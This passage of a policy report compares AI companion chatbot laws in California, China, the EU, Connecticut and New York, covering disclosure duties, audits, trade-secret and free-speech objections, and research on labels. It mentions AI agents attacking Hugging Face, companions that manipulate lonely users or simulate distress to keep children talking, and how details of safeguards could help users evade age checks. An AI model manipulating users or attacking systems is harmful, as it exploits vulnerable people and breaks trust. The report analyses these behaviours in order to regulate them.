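The penalties could be much higher than China's. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a court decided that a missing risk assessment affected every child on the service, an operator with 10,000 child users could owe up to $50 million for negligence. Families can sue over actual harm, but only for breaches of certain protections, such as the crisis protocol and the default settings. They can't sue under Adam's Law over a skipped assessment or audit, so enforcing those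 duties is up to public prosecutors.

### What developers of base models have to report

Adam's Law and China's measures regulate the company that offers the companion. Other laws regulate the developer of the model it runs on, although lawmakers mostly had different dangers in mind.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model, and provide it to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limitations, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare the technical documentation or inform other companies, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what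 the Act calls systemic risk. They still have to publish the summary.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers the AI models that require the most computing power. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), large developers of these models must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, with 72 hours to report an incident.

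These two state laws mainly address catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A companion that slowly persuades one lonely man to stop seeing his friends would fall far below that threshold.

| Law | Who discloses | To whom | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures | Companion provider | Provincial cyberspace office, with a check by app stores | Safety assessment | At launch, for new functions or major technical changes, and at the user thresholds |
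| Adam's Law: risk assessment | Operator that allows minors | Nobody automatically, though the public gets a safety policy | Risks to children and measures against them | Before a new or substantially modified companion, from July 2027 |
| Adam's Law: audit | Operator that allows minors, with revenue of at least $500 million until 2032 | Attorney general and public | Two summaries of different detail | First audit by January 2029, then every two years and before riskier modifications |
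| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Base-model developer | AI Office and national authorities on request, companies using the model, and the public | Technical documentation, abilities and limitations, and a training summary respectively | Kept up to date while the model is on the market |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Public and Office of Emergency Services | Safety framework, release reports and critical incidents | At release, and normally within 15 days of discovering an incident |
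| RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Public and state government | Safety framework and incidents | From January 2027, with 72 hours for incidents |

Article 53 is the only entry in the table under which a developer has to tell an operator what its model can do.

### A companion that remembers and writes first

An invented example shows how these duties would apply to a single update. A company offers a companion in both China and California. It has 400,000 monthly users in each place and total annual revenue of $60 million, admits teenagers, and licenses its base model from another firm. In October 2027, it gives the companion persistent memory and lets it message any user who has been away for a day.

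In China, the company would have to assess the update and file a report with the provincial office because the update adds functions to its service. Other departments may receive the report, and app stores have to check that it exists. Officials would therefore learn that the company had changed something, and a good report would explain what. Users would find out when the companion messaged them unprompted or mentioned something from last month.

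In California, the update is almost certainly a substantial modification, because remembering users and starting conversations make the companion work very differently. The company therefore has to assess the risks to children before releasing it. The law also requires persistent memory and push notifications to be off by default for children, and only a parent can turn them on, though the company has some leeway over memory for 16- and 17-year-olds if it adds effective safeguards. Because the company also has to promote its parental controls, parents would probably hear about the new abilities before anyone else.

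The attorney general would probably hear nothing about the update. The company's revenue is too low for an audit, and it doesn't have to file its risk assessment. Adam's Law also doesn't require it to tell adult users anything about the update. SB 53 and the RAISE Act wouldn't apply, since the developer of the base model hasn't released anything.

Revenue of $600 million would make no difference in October 2027, because the first audit isn't due until January 2029. If the company waited until 2030 to release the update, it would need an audit beforehand only if its own risk assessment found that the update increased the risk to children. A company in a hurry has an incentive to find no increase. The next regular audit might expose a careless assessment, but that audit could come two years after the release.

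The result would also change if the companion could message a user's friends. The rule on push notifications wouldn't obviously cover those messages, so much more would depend on the quality of the risk assessment.

### Whether regulators could cope

One objection is that oversight bodies don't have enough staff to read what companies send them. They also may not act on the information they collect. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots for safety. Almost a year later, Just Security found that the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

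Technical investigations can also be expensive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate how OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to a news report reproduced in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. OpenAI provided the credits for free, and METR used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Investigating an ordinary companion update would take far less work, but few state consumer protection offices could pay for even one investigation of this size without the company's help.

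California has tried to solve the problem by requiring operators to pay private auditors to do the detailed work. Auditors may be reluctant to find fault with an operator that pays them, so an accompanying measure, AB 1405, sets rules for auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who carries out an AI audit required by state law must first register with California's Government Operations Agency. Registered auditors can't assess their own work or look for a job with the company during the audit. They also can't assign anyone who, as a company employee within the previous year, was materially involved in what is being audited. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry.

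AB 1405 also determines which of two versions of the audit section in Adam's Law applies. If AB 1405 takes effect by 1 January 2027, as expected, the applicable version won't include detailed rules on independence or require the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. Instead, the registered auditor will sign a statement that the audit followed AB 1405. But auditors don't have to register until the deadline for existing operators' first audits. An operator that completes its audit in 2028 could therefore use an auditor who meets the definition of "independent" in Adam's Law but isn't yet subject to the detailed rules.

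Even a registry could cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the Government Operations Agency's 2025 estimate for an earlier version of AB 1405 (Senate Committee on Appropriations, *AB 1405*, 2025).

California also passed SB 813, under which the same agency will designate "independent verification organisations" to assess AI systems and models. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes this as a voluntary framework. It could increase the supply of competent auditors, but it doesn't require any companion operator to use one. (Industry groups object to parts of both the audits and the verification scheme.)

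The lack of staff is a stronger argument against long reports than against disclosure in general. If operators had to submit the name of each base model, a list of tools and the date of every significant change in a standard format, a small team could search the entries after a complaint instead of reading them all. Neither China nor California requires this. Both ask operators for written accounts of risks, which take longer to read and are harder to compare.

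### Adults, and what the operator does not know

Under Adam's Law, an operator that keeps children out of its service only has to check users' ages and publish a high-level description of how it does so. It doesn't need a risk assessment or an audit. An operator can skip the age checks if it gives every user the protections meant for children. It is unclear whether it must still assess risks and commission audits in that case, because most of the law applies to operators that allow children "once age has been determined".

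Adults may benefit indirectly from the tests if they use the same companion as teenagers, but not if they use an adults-only service, even one that offers the kind of romantic companion people become most attached to. The assessments under China's measures cover services for users of every age, which shows that a legislature could include adults. Confidential reporting is no better suited to children than to adults. California limited it to children because its law is a child safety law, and extending it to adults would mostly mean rewriting the definition of harm.

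The gap between operator and developer is harder to fix. An operator can report only what it knows, which may not include how other companies trained the model it uses. Adam's Law requires the operator to assess the finished companion but doesn't require the developer to help. If the developer changes a model on its own servers without telling the operator, the operator can't assess the change beforehand and may not find out until users complain.

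Article 53 of the EU AI Act is the best existing answer because it requires model developers to pass on information about abilities and limitations. But its exemption for open-source models leaves out much of the companion market. Chub AI runs entirely on community models, and if those models have free and open-source licences, their developers generally don't have to give it documentation. An operator in this position would have to run its own tests on the model, or at least tell the regulator that it hasn't.

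In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese lawyers 董 and 汪 (2026) similarly argue that China's measures leave the position of the regulated parties unclear. They propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. A developer that supplies the base model could presumably count as an indirect provider, and a regulator could then question it without going through the operator.

AB 1405 offers a more modest remedy by requiring an auditor's report to describe any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems or access available to the auditor. If a developer refused to share its test results, a careful auditor would record that. The attorney general might still not find out, because Adam's Law doesn't list these gaps among the subjects an operator's summary must cover. To read about them, the attorney general might first need a reason to request the full report.

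## The case for limiting what companies must disclose

People who want to keep compulsory disclosure narrow mostly agree that companies should look for dangers in their companions, but they object to rules that make companies write down what they find in a form that rivals, litigants or the public can read. In April 2026, the California Chamber of Commerce and four other trade groups took this position in a letter to the California Senate, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), on the bill that became Adam's Law. The other four were the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Civil Justice Association of California, the Insights Association and the Software Information Industry Association.

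The groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, but they called it "an important step in the right direction". They liked that it let children use AI with extra protections and relied on an existing system for checking ages. Their complaints about disclosure concerned risk assessments and audits. The bill didn't require operators to name their base models, list abilities or announce updates, so the groups had no reason to discuss these disclosures. Some of their arguments apply to them much better than others.

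### Candour and lawsuits

The groups say that companies routinely assess risks and keep the results confidential, partly to protect their methods and partly "to avoid legal exposure". If companies had to publish detailed assessments, their staff would write them with a future court case in mind. For example, a product manager might suspect that a new memory feature keeps lonely teenagers up at night. In a private memo, she can say so bluntly and ask for two more weeks of testing. If she expects a plaintiff's lawyer to read the memo aloud in court, she has a reason to tone it down or skip the testing.

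This is a serious problem for hidden abilities, because a company has to search for the ones it doesn't know about, and no law can easily make it search thoroughly. But the groups seem to have overstated what the bill required. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis written a week later, lists a duty to publish a child safety policy but no duty to publish the assessments behind it. The enacted law doesn't require companies to publish those assessments either.

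Confidential filing, the usual reply to the candour argument, keeps companies' assessments from rivals and journalists but does not protect companies in lawsuits. Under Adam's Law, the attorney general can still use a confidential audit report for enforcement, and nothing stops a family that sues from demanding the operator's own risk assessment.

A legislature that wanted more candour could keep assessments out of private lawsuits while leaving them open to regulators. Federal law similarly bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board accident reports as evidence in suits for damages. Shielding assessments this way would be a large loss for families, since an assessment may be the best proof that the company knew about a danger. California didn't offer this protection, and the trade groups didn't ask for it.

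Disclosing plain facts, such as the date on which the company replaced the model, is much less of a problem because an engineer can't soften them the way she might soften her opinion of a risk.

### Auditors and emotional harm

The trade groups say that companies audited under European laws such as the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, have had few qualified auditors to choose from, have spent millions of dollars on outside fees, and have to begin each audit as soon as the last one ends. A company as small as Nomi couldn't afford such audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) records that the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, also complained of disproportionate costs.

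A shortage of auditors may not last, because accountants want to do the work. The California Society of Certified Public Accountants told the Assembly that AI-related assurance already falls within its members' scope of practice.

The groups also argue that there is no clear standard for auditing emotional harm, a problem that would remain even with plenty of auditors. The bill covered severe and reasonably foreseeable emotional harm to "a reasonable child", who could be any age up to 17. An anxious nine-year-old and a confident 17-year-old may react very differently to the same message. The groups add that an auditing firm has little chance of reaching clear conclusions when academics who have spent their careers studying technology's effects haven't.

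Adam's Law mostly avoids this difficulty because its auditors don't have to measure anyone's distress. They report on whether the operator has suitable policies, whether it follows them, and what it did to test its protections. An accountant could do much of this. But an operator might pass its audit with a companion that makes teenagers lonelier, if its policies were in order and nobody had tested for loneliness.

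These are weak arguments against auditing abilities, origins and changes. An auditor does not need to know child psychology to compare an operator's list of tools with the connections in its software, or an announced update with the company's deployment records.

### Trade secrets

TechNet, another industry group, objected to giving outside auditors sensitive technical information. It also objected to sending audit reports to the attorney general, which it called a "mandatory government disclosure mechanism" for proprietary information "even if nominally kept confidential". The worry has some basis, because California's Public Records Act lets anyone request a record that a state agency holds, including one filed by a company, unless a specific exemption covers it.

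The Florida Senate's *SB 1346* (2026), a bill to exempt certain information about operators from public records requests, gives the standard reasons for keeping trade secrets confidential. A trade secret is valuable because other people don't know it, so releasing it could destroy that value and give competitors an unfair advantage.

Adam's Law addresses much of this by restricting auditors and allowing trade secrets to be redacted, though an operator can't redact something merely because it is embarrassing. Auditors may also have a separate duty to protect confidential information under AB 1405, the law on AI auditors, since an early draft restricted them from disclosing it (LegiPlex, 2025).

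A trade-secret exception needs good limits, because the company makes the first decision about what is secret. A sensible rule would let companies hide how an ability works but not that it exists. For example, the invented companion described earlier estimates a user's loneliness from her voice and times its subscription offers accordingly. The method of estimating loneliness could well be a trade secret, but the company should still have to disclose that the companion does this, because that is what the user most needs to know.

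Base models are a harder case because an operator may have spent months finding a cheap one that plays characters well, and a rival could save that time by reading its name in a notice. But this seems a fairly small loss compared with publishing a carefully written system prompt. An operator that is still worried could give the name to a regulator and tell users only when the model changes.

### Details that help people defeat safeguards

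Descriptions of safeguards can help people get around them. The Florida bill mentions the related risk that documents sent to the state might reveal weaknesses in an operator's data security. With companions, users themselves may try to get past the safeguards. For example, a teenager who learns that the age check looks for mentions of homework could avoid the topic.

Adam's Law comes close to creating this problem. An operator's public child safety policy must describe its "methodology for identifying a user likely to be a child" and what the operator does when it identifies one. But the law requires only a "high-level description". A statement such as "We estimate age from writing style and account activity" would give parents a rough idea of what the company does without much helping a teenager evade the check. A list of the words that trigger the check would help the teenager much more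 than his parents.

A summary with the details removed is therefore a good answer in most cases. Security specialists also have a principle, from the 19th-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. A safeguard that fails once people can read about it was probably weak already. But the principle is less reassuring for language models than for codes, because a companion's filters have no key. They recognise patterns, and someone who knows the patterns can avoid them.

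Naming the base model also creates a security risk. If a companion runs on a model that anyone can download, an attacker who knows which one can practise attacks on her own computer, where the operator can't see her failed attempts. This risk applies mainly to downloadable models, though, and keeping the name secret helps only until someone works it out another way.

Knowing that a companion can search the web or that its memory recently changed rarely helps anyone get around a safeguard. Anthropic and xAI already publish system prompts, which reveal far more. If an ability is a safeguard, such as a tool that detects suicidal messages, the company can disclose that the tool exists but keep its settings private.

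### Notices and role-play

Some users want their companion to stay in character. An adult acting out a detective story with a companion doesn't need to be reminded that the detective is software, and the reminder may spoil the story she paid for. On this view, repeated notices treat adults as if they didn't understand what they were using. The Assembly committee quotes research by Fraser and colleagues suggesting that users "are often fully aware in reflective moments" that companions aren't real people, though they still find the experience meaningful.

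This objection to current law is rather weak. New York requires a reminder every three hours, which would interrupt the evening with the detective once at most, and California requires no notice to adults when it is obvious that the companion is software. The objection would be much stronger against a law requiring companions to announce every new ability and update mid-conversation.

Operators can avoid most of the damage by putting notices outside the conversation. They can describe abilities in the settings and announce updates by email or before a session starts. The companion can also answer truthfully when users ask. Operators would still need to tell users once, before they first use the companion, about abilities they have no reason to suspect.

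Companies don't always protect the role-play by staying silent about a change, either. The Replika user whose companion suddenly rebuffed him in February 2023 lost the illusion and had to find out why afterwards. A message from the company the day before would have disturbed him less.

The state has more reason to interrupt children than adults, and less reason to assume that they chose the illusion knowingly. The trade groups complained that the bill required notices for children "periodically" without saying how often, while counting every missed notice as a separate violation. The enacted law still doesn't define "periodically", but it omits the rule about separate violations.

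### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it, and this protection extends to companies. When a law dictates what a speaker must say, courts generally apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 US Supreme Court decision. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The court allowed the state to require that disclosure. Under the *Zauderer* standard, a state can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.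 Several federal appeals courts have since accepted purposes other than preventing deception, such as public health.

The Supreme Court showed the limits of this exception in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The court held that *Zauderer* didn't apply because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centre's own, and because abortion was a controversial subject. Unlicensed centres had to state that they had no medical licence, a factual notice that the court found would probably fail even under *Zauderer*. California had shown only a hypothetical harm, and a billboard saying "Choose Life" might have needed a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages. The court added that it wasn't questioning long-accepted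 health and safety warnings or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to the technology industry, as it concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found that this requirement was probably unconstitutional because it made companies express views on contested political subjects. The state later agreed not to enforce that part of the law, though companies still have to publish their terms of service.

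Two sample notices show where a companion law might stand:

- "This companion runs on model X."
- "This companion may manipulate you."

The notice about model X states a fact about the operator's own product that someone with access to the operator's records can check. It takes no side in any public argument. The state would have the most difficulty showing that the notice is needed, since *NIFLA* requires more than a hypothetical harm. A survey showing that users make false assumptions about who built their companion would help a great deal. The burden on operators would depend on the form of the notice. A web page listing the models would probably be acceptable, but an operator like Chai, which may use two models within a minute, could reasonably object to a notice on every message. xAI's pending appeal against California's training-data law may clarify how the Ninth Circuit treats disclosures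 of this kind.

The notice about manipulation would be much harder to defend. "Manipulate" is partly a moral judgement, and people disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. The law would make the operator accuse itself of something it may sincerely deny, even if no one had tested its product. A state could call the notice a health warning, but it would then need strong evidence of harm, which the trade groups say doesn't exist.

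A better notice for the invented companion would read, "This companion estimates how lonely you sound and uses this to time subscription offers." Courts would be much more likely to uphold this notice under *Zauderer* because it describes what the product does and leaves the judgement to the user. It would also be more useful to her than a general warning about manipulation. The constitutional limit therefore weakens the case for disclosing abilities less than it might first appear to.

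Confidential filing doesn't solve the constitutional problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online companies assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material. Companies had to give these assessments to the attorney general only on request, and the public couldn't see them. The court still found that requiring companies to give opinions about harm to children was probably unlawful compelled speech. Opponents could make a similar argument against the risk assessments in Adam's Law, but it might not succeed, because that law concerns harm from the company's own product and doesn't require the company to send its assessment to anyone.

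The Assembly committee's staff discussed the related question of whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech. They lean towards the view that speech a machine generates on its own is not protected. In a Florida case over the death of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI, a judge rejected the company's First Amendment defence and let the claim continue under product liability law, after which the parties settled. The staff also quote the law professor Eugene Volokh and his co-authors, who think that output might be protected when people have carefully shaped it to express their own views. The question matters a lot for laws that restrict what companions say, but less for notices, because a notice requires the company itself to speak, and the company has free speech rights however courts classify its chatbot.

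### What California's legislature accepted

A comparison of the April letter with the enacted text on GovBuddy shows that the trade groups got much of what they asked for:

| What the trade groups wanted | What the enacted law does |
|---|---|
| Link privacy and discrimination harms to existing law | Uses almost exactly the wording they suggested |
| Define harms in terms of children, not all "users" | Covers only harms from a child's use |
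| A more concrete definition of emotional harm | Keeps the "reasonable child", but families who sue over emotional harm must show serious emotional distress |
| Less prescriptive risk assessments than a yearly review of five set factors | Requires an assessment before a new or substantially modified release, and drops the five factors |
| Let the legislature, not the attorney general, decide the role of audits | Sets out the audits in the statute itself |
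| No sharing of audit reports with researchers or advocacy groups | Contains no power to share them with either |
| Relief from the burden of outside audits | Keeps audits, but makes them less frequent and exempts smaller operators until 2032 |
| No punitive damages or undefined penalties | Doesn't mention punitive damages, and caps civil penalties |
| Narrower limits on the use of children's data | Covers data gathered through the companion, and lists permitted uses |
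| Time to see how SB 243 works first | Goes ahead, but removes SB 243's overlapping duties towards minors |

The legislature accepted the changes on privacy and discrimination within weeks, and the version before the Senate in late April no longer let advocacy groups see audit reports. The largest concessions on disclosure came much later. The June draft still included annual audits and access for researchers, and LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists only two later rounds of amendments, on 17 and 28 August, so the legislature must have dropped these provisions in the two weeks before the final votes on 31 August.

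The trade groups weren't necessarily responsible for every change that suited them. Oakland Privacy, which wanted the bill to cover adults as well, had also recommended audits every two years. The votes don't suggest that the bill lacked support in the legislature. The Senate had passed a stricter version 39 to 0 in May, and the Assembly's committees approved the bill by wide margins. Governor Gavin Newsom may have been a bigger concern. He had vetoed a related bill in 2025 because he feared it could lead to a total ban on minors using these products.

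The legislature didn't accept the groups' claim that outside audits generally do nothing for safety, and it kept the audits. A year earlier, the industry had persuaded legislators to remove audits from SB 243, according to TechNet.

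## The case for restricting abilities instead of disclosing them

Some people share the trade groups' doubts about notices but draw the opposite conclusion. Companion users often know they are talking to software, and it affects them anyway. Suppose a 14-year-old types "goodnight" and her companion replies that it gets lonely when she leaves. She may know that a program can't be lonely and still stay up for another half hour. On this view, a notice adds nothing she doesn't already know, so the law should stop the companion from sending her such messages.

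The argument for restriction is much stronger for some abilities than others. A user who learns that her companion looks people up on the web can stop typing her sister's full name, so disclosure largely solves the problem. A companion's plea not to leave works even on people who see through it. The invented companion that estimates loneliness from a user's voice falls in between. A user who knows about this ability can distrust the subscription offers, but she can't easily stop sounding lonely.

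Common Sense Media is the most prominent supporter of restrictions. It sponsored California's vetoed AB 1064 and worked with Senator Kristen Gonzalez and the state attorney general's office on New York's new law, according to the New York State Senate. Some academics also doubt that warnings can do enough. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog questions whether telling users that ChatGPT can make mistakes protects them from treating it as human, and suggests that even a better-designed intervention may not override such a deep human tendency.

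### Labels on persuasive messages

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people resist a message more when they know that an AI wrote it. In June 2024, the researchers had GPT-4o write four messages, each supporting a policy that few people had strong views about, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

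The messages shifted support by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label made almost no difference. Support was 0.11 points higher with the AI label than with no label and 1.04 points lower than with the human label, and neither difference was statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the comparison with no label runs from −1.73 to 1.96, so the label could have removed at most about a fifth of the effect. People had noticed the label, since 94.6 per cent of those shown it believed it. Older participants were a partial exception, as they responded about three points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

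This is good evidence that people can believe a notice without being less persuaded. But the participants read one well-argued message about a policy, and the label described the AI as an expert, which may have made the message more convincing. A companion has months to persuade someone, and it often appeals to feelings. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that a label might matter more if AI messages became more personal and human-sounding.

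Other experiments have found larger effects. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human, especially when the supposed human was an expert. In another, people thought less of the source when they learned that an AI had written the advice, but they were just as willing to use it. Disclosure made very little difference in a third set of experiments, which matched messages to each reader's personality. That result is probably the most relevant to companions, because persistent memory lets them tailor what they say to each user.

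### Reminders for lonely users

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, argue in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that mandatory reminders like New York's could be useless or even harmful for some people. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the paper. Laestadius says it would be a mistake to assume reminders will do much for users who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation.

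The possible harm from a reminder depends on what the user is discussing. Someone who turns to a companion because she has nobody else may feel worse when a message reminds her that she is alone. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, Campos-Castillo also points to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. A reminder that the companion belongs to a different reality could be dangerous for someone thinking this way, though it might do little harm in a calmer conversation.

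This is a hypothesis, not an experimental result. The two researchers don't want to abolish reminders, and they call for studies of the best wording and timing. According to Michigan State University (2026), they also want to know how reminders affect the development of emotional dependence. Their argument is therefore a reason to be careful with compulsory reminders, but a weak reason to ban anything.

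The labels and reminders also tell people only that they are dealing with an AI, so they don't test disclosure of abilities. A user who dismisses repeated reminders that her companion is software might react very differently to learning that it estimates her mood.

### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Research on conflicts of interest is closer to the problem of hidden abilities, because an operator may use such an ability to make money at the user's expense. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes the best-known experiment. Participants called estimators guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers with better information about the jar suggested values to them. Some advisers earned whatever their estimator earned. Others earned more if their estimator guessed too high, and the researchers told only some estimators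 about this conflict.

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) found that advisers exaggerated more when the estimators they advised knew about their conflict of interest, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure therefore raised the advisers' earnings and lowered the estimators'. A later study, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), looked at why. Some advisers exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount what they say. Disclosure also seems to ease people's consciences, since participants judged misleading advice to be less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict beforehand.

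In another experiment described by Loewenstein and colleagues, people were more likely to follow advice when the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest. Choosers picked one of two dice, each with its own set of prizes. Die A was worth more than twice as much on average, and about 92 per cent of people in pilot tests preferred it. But some advisers could win a prize only if the chooser picked die B. When these advisers recommended B without revealing their interest, 52 per cent of choosers followed the advice. When they revealed it, 81 per cent did. The disclosure made choosers trust the advice less, but they also felt more uncomfortable rejecting it, because that would imply they thought the adviser was corrupt.

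Disclosure could ease the consciences of the people who design a companion. A product team might feel freer to exploit users' moods after mentioning the practice on a settings page. Disclosure could also make users uncomfortable about refusing an offer, because some worry about hurting their companion's feelings. If the companion itself announced that the company profits from an upgrade, refusing might feel like letting a friend down. In follow-up studies, people were less likely to follow bad advice if an outside source told them privately about the adviser's conflict of interest, if they had time to think, or if they could decide in private. An operator would therefore probably do better to disclose such conflicts by email, and wait a day before taking payment, than to have the companion mention them in conversation.

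These experiments don't show that disclosure generally backfires. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory results are mixed, though they argue that studies with encouraging results often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Loewenstein and colleagues also cite earlier findings that public disclosures, such as health and safety warnings, more often bring benefits by changing the discloser's behaviour than by changing the audience's. An operator that had to publish that it times offers for when users are lonely might stop doing so, which could protect even users who never read the notice.

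### The "capable of" test in California and Connecticut

AB 1064 would have restricted abilities most directly. It would have barred companies from making available to a child any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of specified harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit interactions with the child, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025). According to Plural Policy's (2025) summary, the attorney general could have sought civil penalties, and children who suffered actual harm could have sued.

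The word "capable" is a problem because a language model can produce an enormous range of sentences, and training and filters make harmful ones rarer without ruling them out. If a companion encouraged self-harm once in ten million conversations, its operator would have done well by most standards, but the companion would still be capable of doing so. The word "foreseeably" helps little, because everyone in the industry can foresee that safeguards sometimes fail.

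CCIA (2025), one of the trade groups that later wrote to the Senate about Adam's Law, joined others in asking Newsom to veto the bill that he went on to reject for fear of a total ban for minors. The group cited vague definitions and unreasonable knowledge standards. Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025, hours after signing a law requiring reminders (Newsday, 2025). Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar pressure campaign by technology companies.

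Connecticut then came close to adopting the same test. The April 2026 version of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) would have barred operators from offering a companion to minors if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" any of several harmful behaviours. These included romantic interaction and prioritising validation of the user's beliefs over factual accuracy. In May, DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) warned that this wording might amount to a ban on chatbots for under-18s, because guardrails that reliably prevent particular outputs are so hard to build.

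The law that Connecticut enacted on 27 May (Hunton, 2026) doesn't contain the "capable of" test, although Tobey and colleagues still attributed that test to the state in September. The final text from the Connecticut General Assembly applies from January 2027 to operators that know, or have reason to believe, that a user is under 18. They must have measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed behaviours. An operator could therefore comply even if its companion occasionally says something terrible. But the industry has a lot of influence over its own standards, and if most operators do little, a new operator may not have to do much either.

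Connecticut's list is fairly specific about manipulation. Operators must prevent companions from using techniques such as these to keep a child talking:

- simulating loneliness, guilt or distress when the child wants to leave or delete the account
- encouraging the child to hide things from a parent
- discouraging breaks
- asking for a purchase by suggesting that it is necessary to maintain the relationship

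The first item covers the companion that says it is lonely at bedtime. The last probably doesn't cover the companion that times its subscription offers to the user's loneliness, as long as the offers are politely worded. Lawmakers can only list the abilities they have thought of. Some terms are also unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that the law doesn't define "inappropriate emotional dependence".

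The same act has an unusual disclosure rule that also protects adults. Since 1 October 2026, companies selling AI subscriptions to Connecticut residents have had to say before taking payment whether they can remove functions or reduce their quality. They must also disclose new or changed limits at renewal. A Replika customer who bought a year's subscription in January 2023 would have learned from such a notice that the company could remove features, but not that it was about to remove one.

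### New York's Article 48

Governor Kathy Hochul signed Article 48 on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It goes much further than Connecticut's law. According to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), it covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language. General assistants therefore count, with exceptions for internal business tools and for customer service or research tools that can't discuss anything else. With minors, a chatbot may not:

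- suggest that it is human, alive or feels emotions, or deceive them about its mechanical nature
- claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure
- offer personal opinions, make emotional appeals or flatter the user
- ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- use health or personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours ago or in any earlier session
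- promote suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help
- put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails
- produce sexually explicit material

The attorney general can restrict other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. Violations can cost up to $25,000 each, and a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on them. Families can't sue under the law, according to Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026).

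The memory limit shows most clearly how restriction differs from disclosure. A disclosure law would tell a teenager that her companion remembers what she said about her depression last month, while Article 48 stops the companion from using it. According to The Straits Times' *New York passes law restricting children’s use of AI chatbots*, Hochul said at the signing ceremony that chatbots would no longer be able to keep sensitive information about minors' emotional and physical health.

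### The European ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has protected adults as well as children by banning AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to distort a person's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead her to make a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, with similar conditions about distorted behaviour and harm.

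Loneliness isn't on that list, though a lawyer could argue that severe isolation is a social situation. Significant harm would be harder to show. An unwanted month's subscription surely doesn't qualify, but a year of heavy spending or withdrawal from friends might. An operator could also argue that a user who knew about the technique had made an informed decision. Supporters of restriction would reply that this assumes knowing about an influence is enough to resist it, which the experiments call into question.

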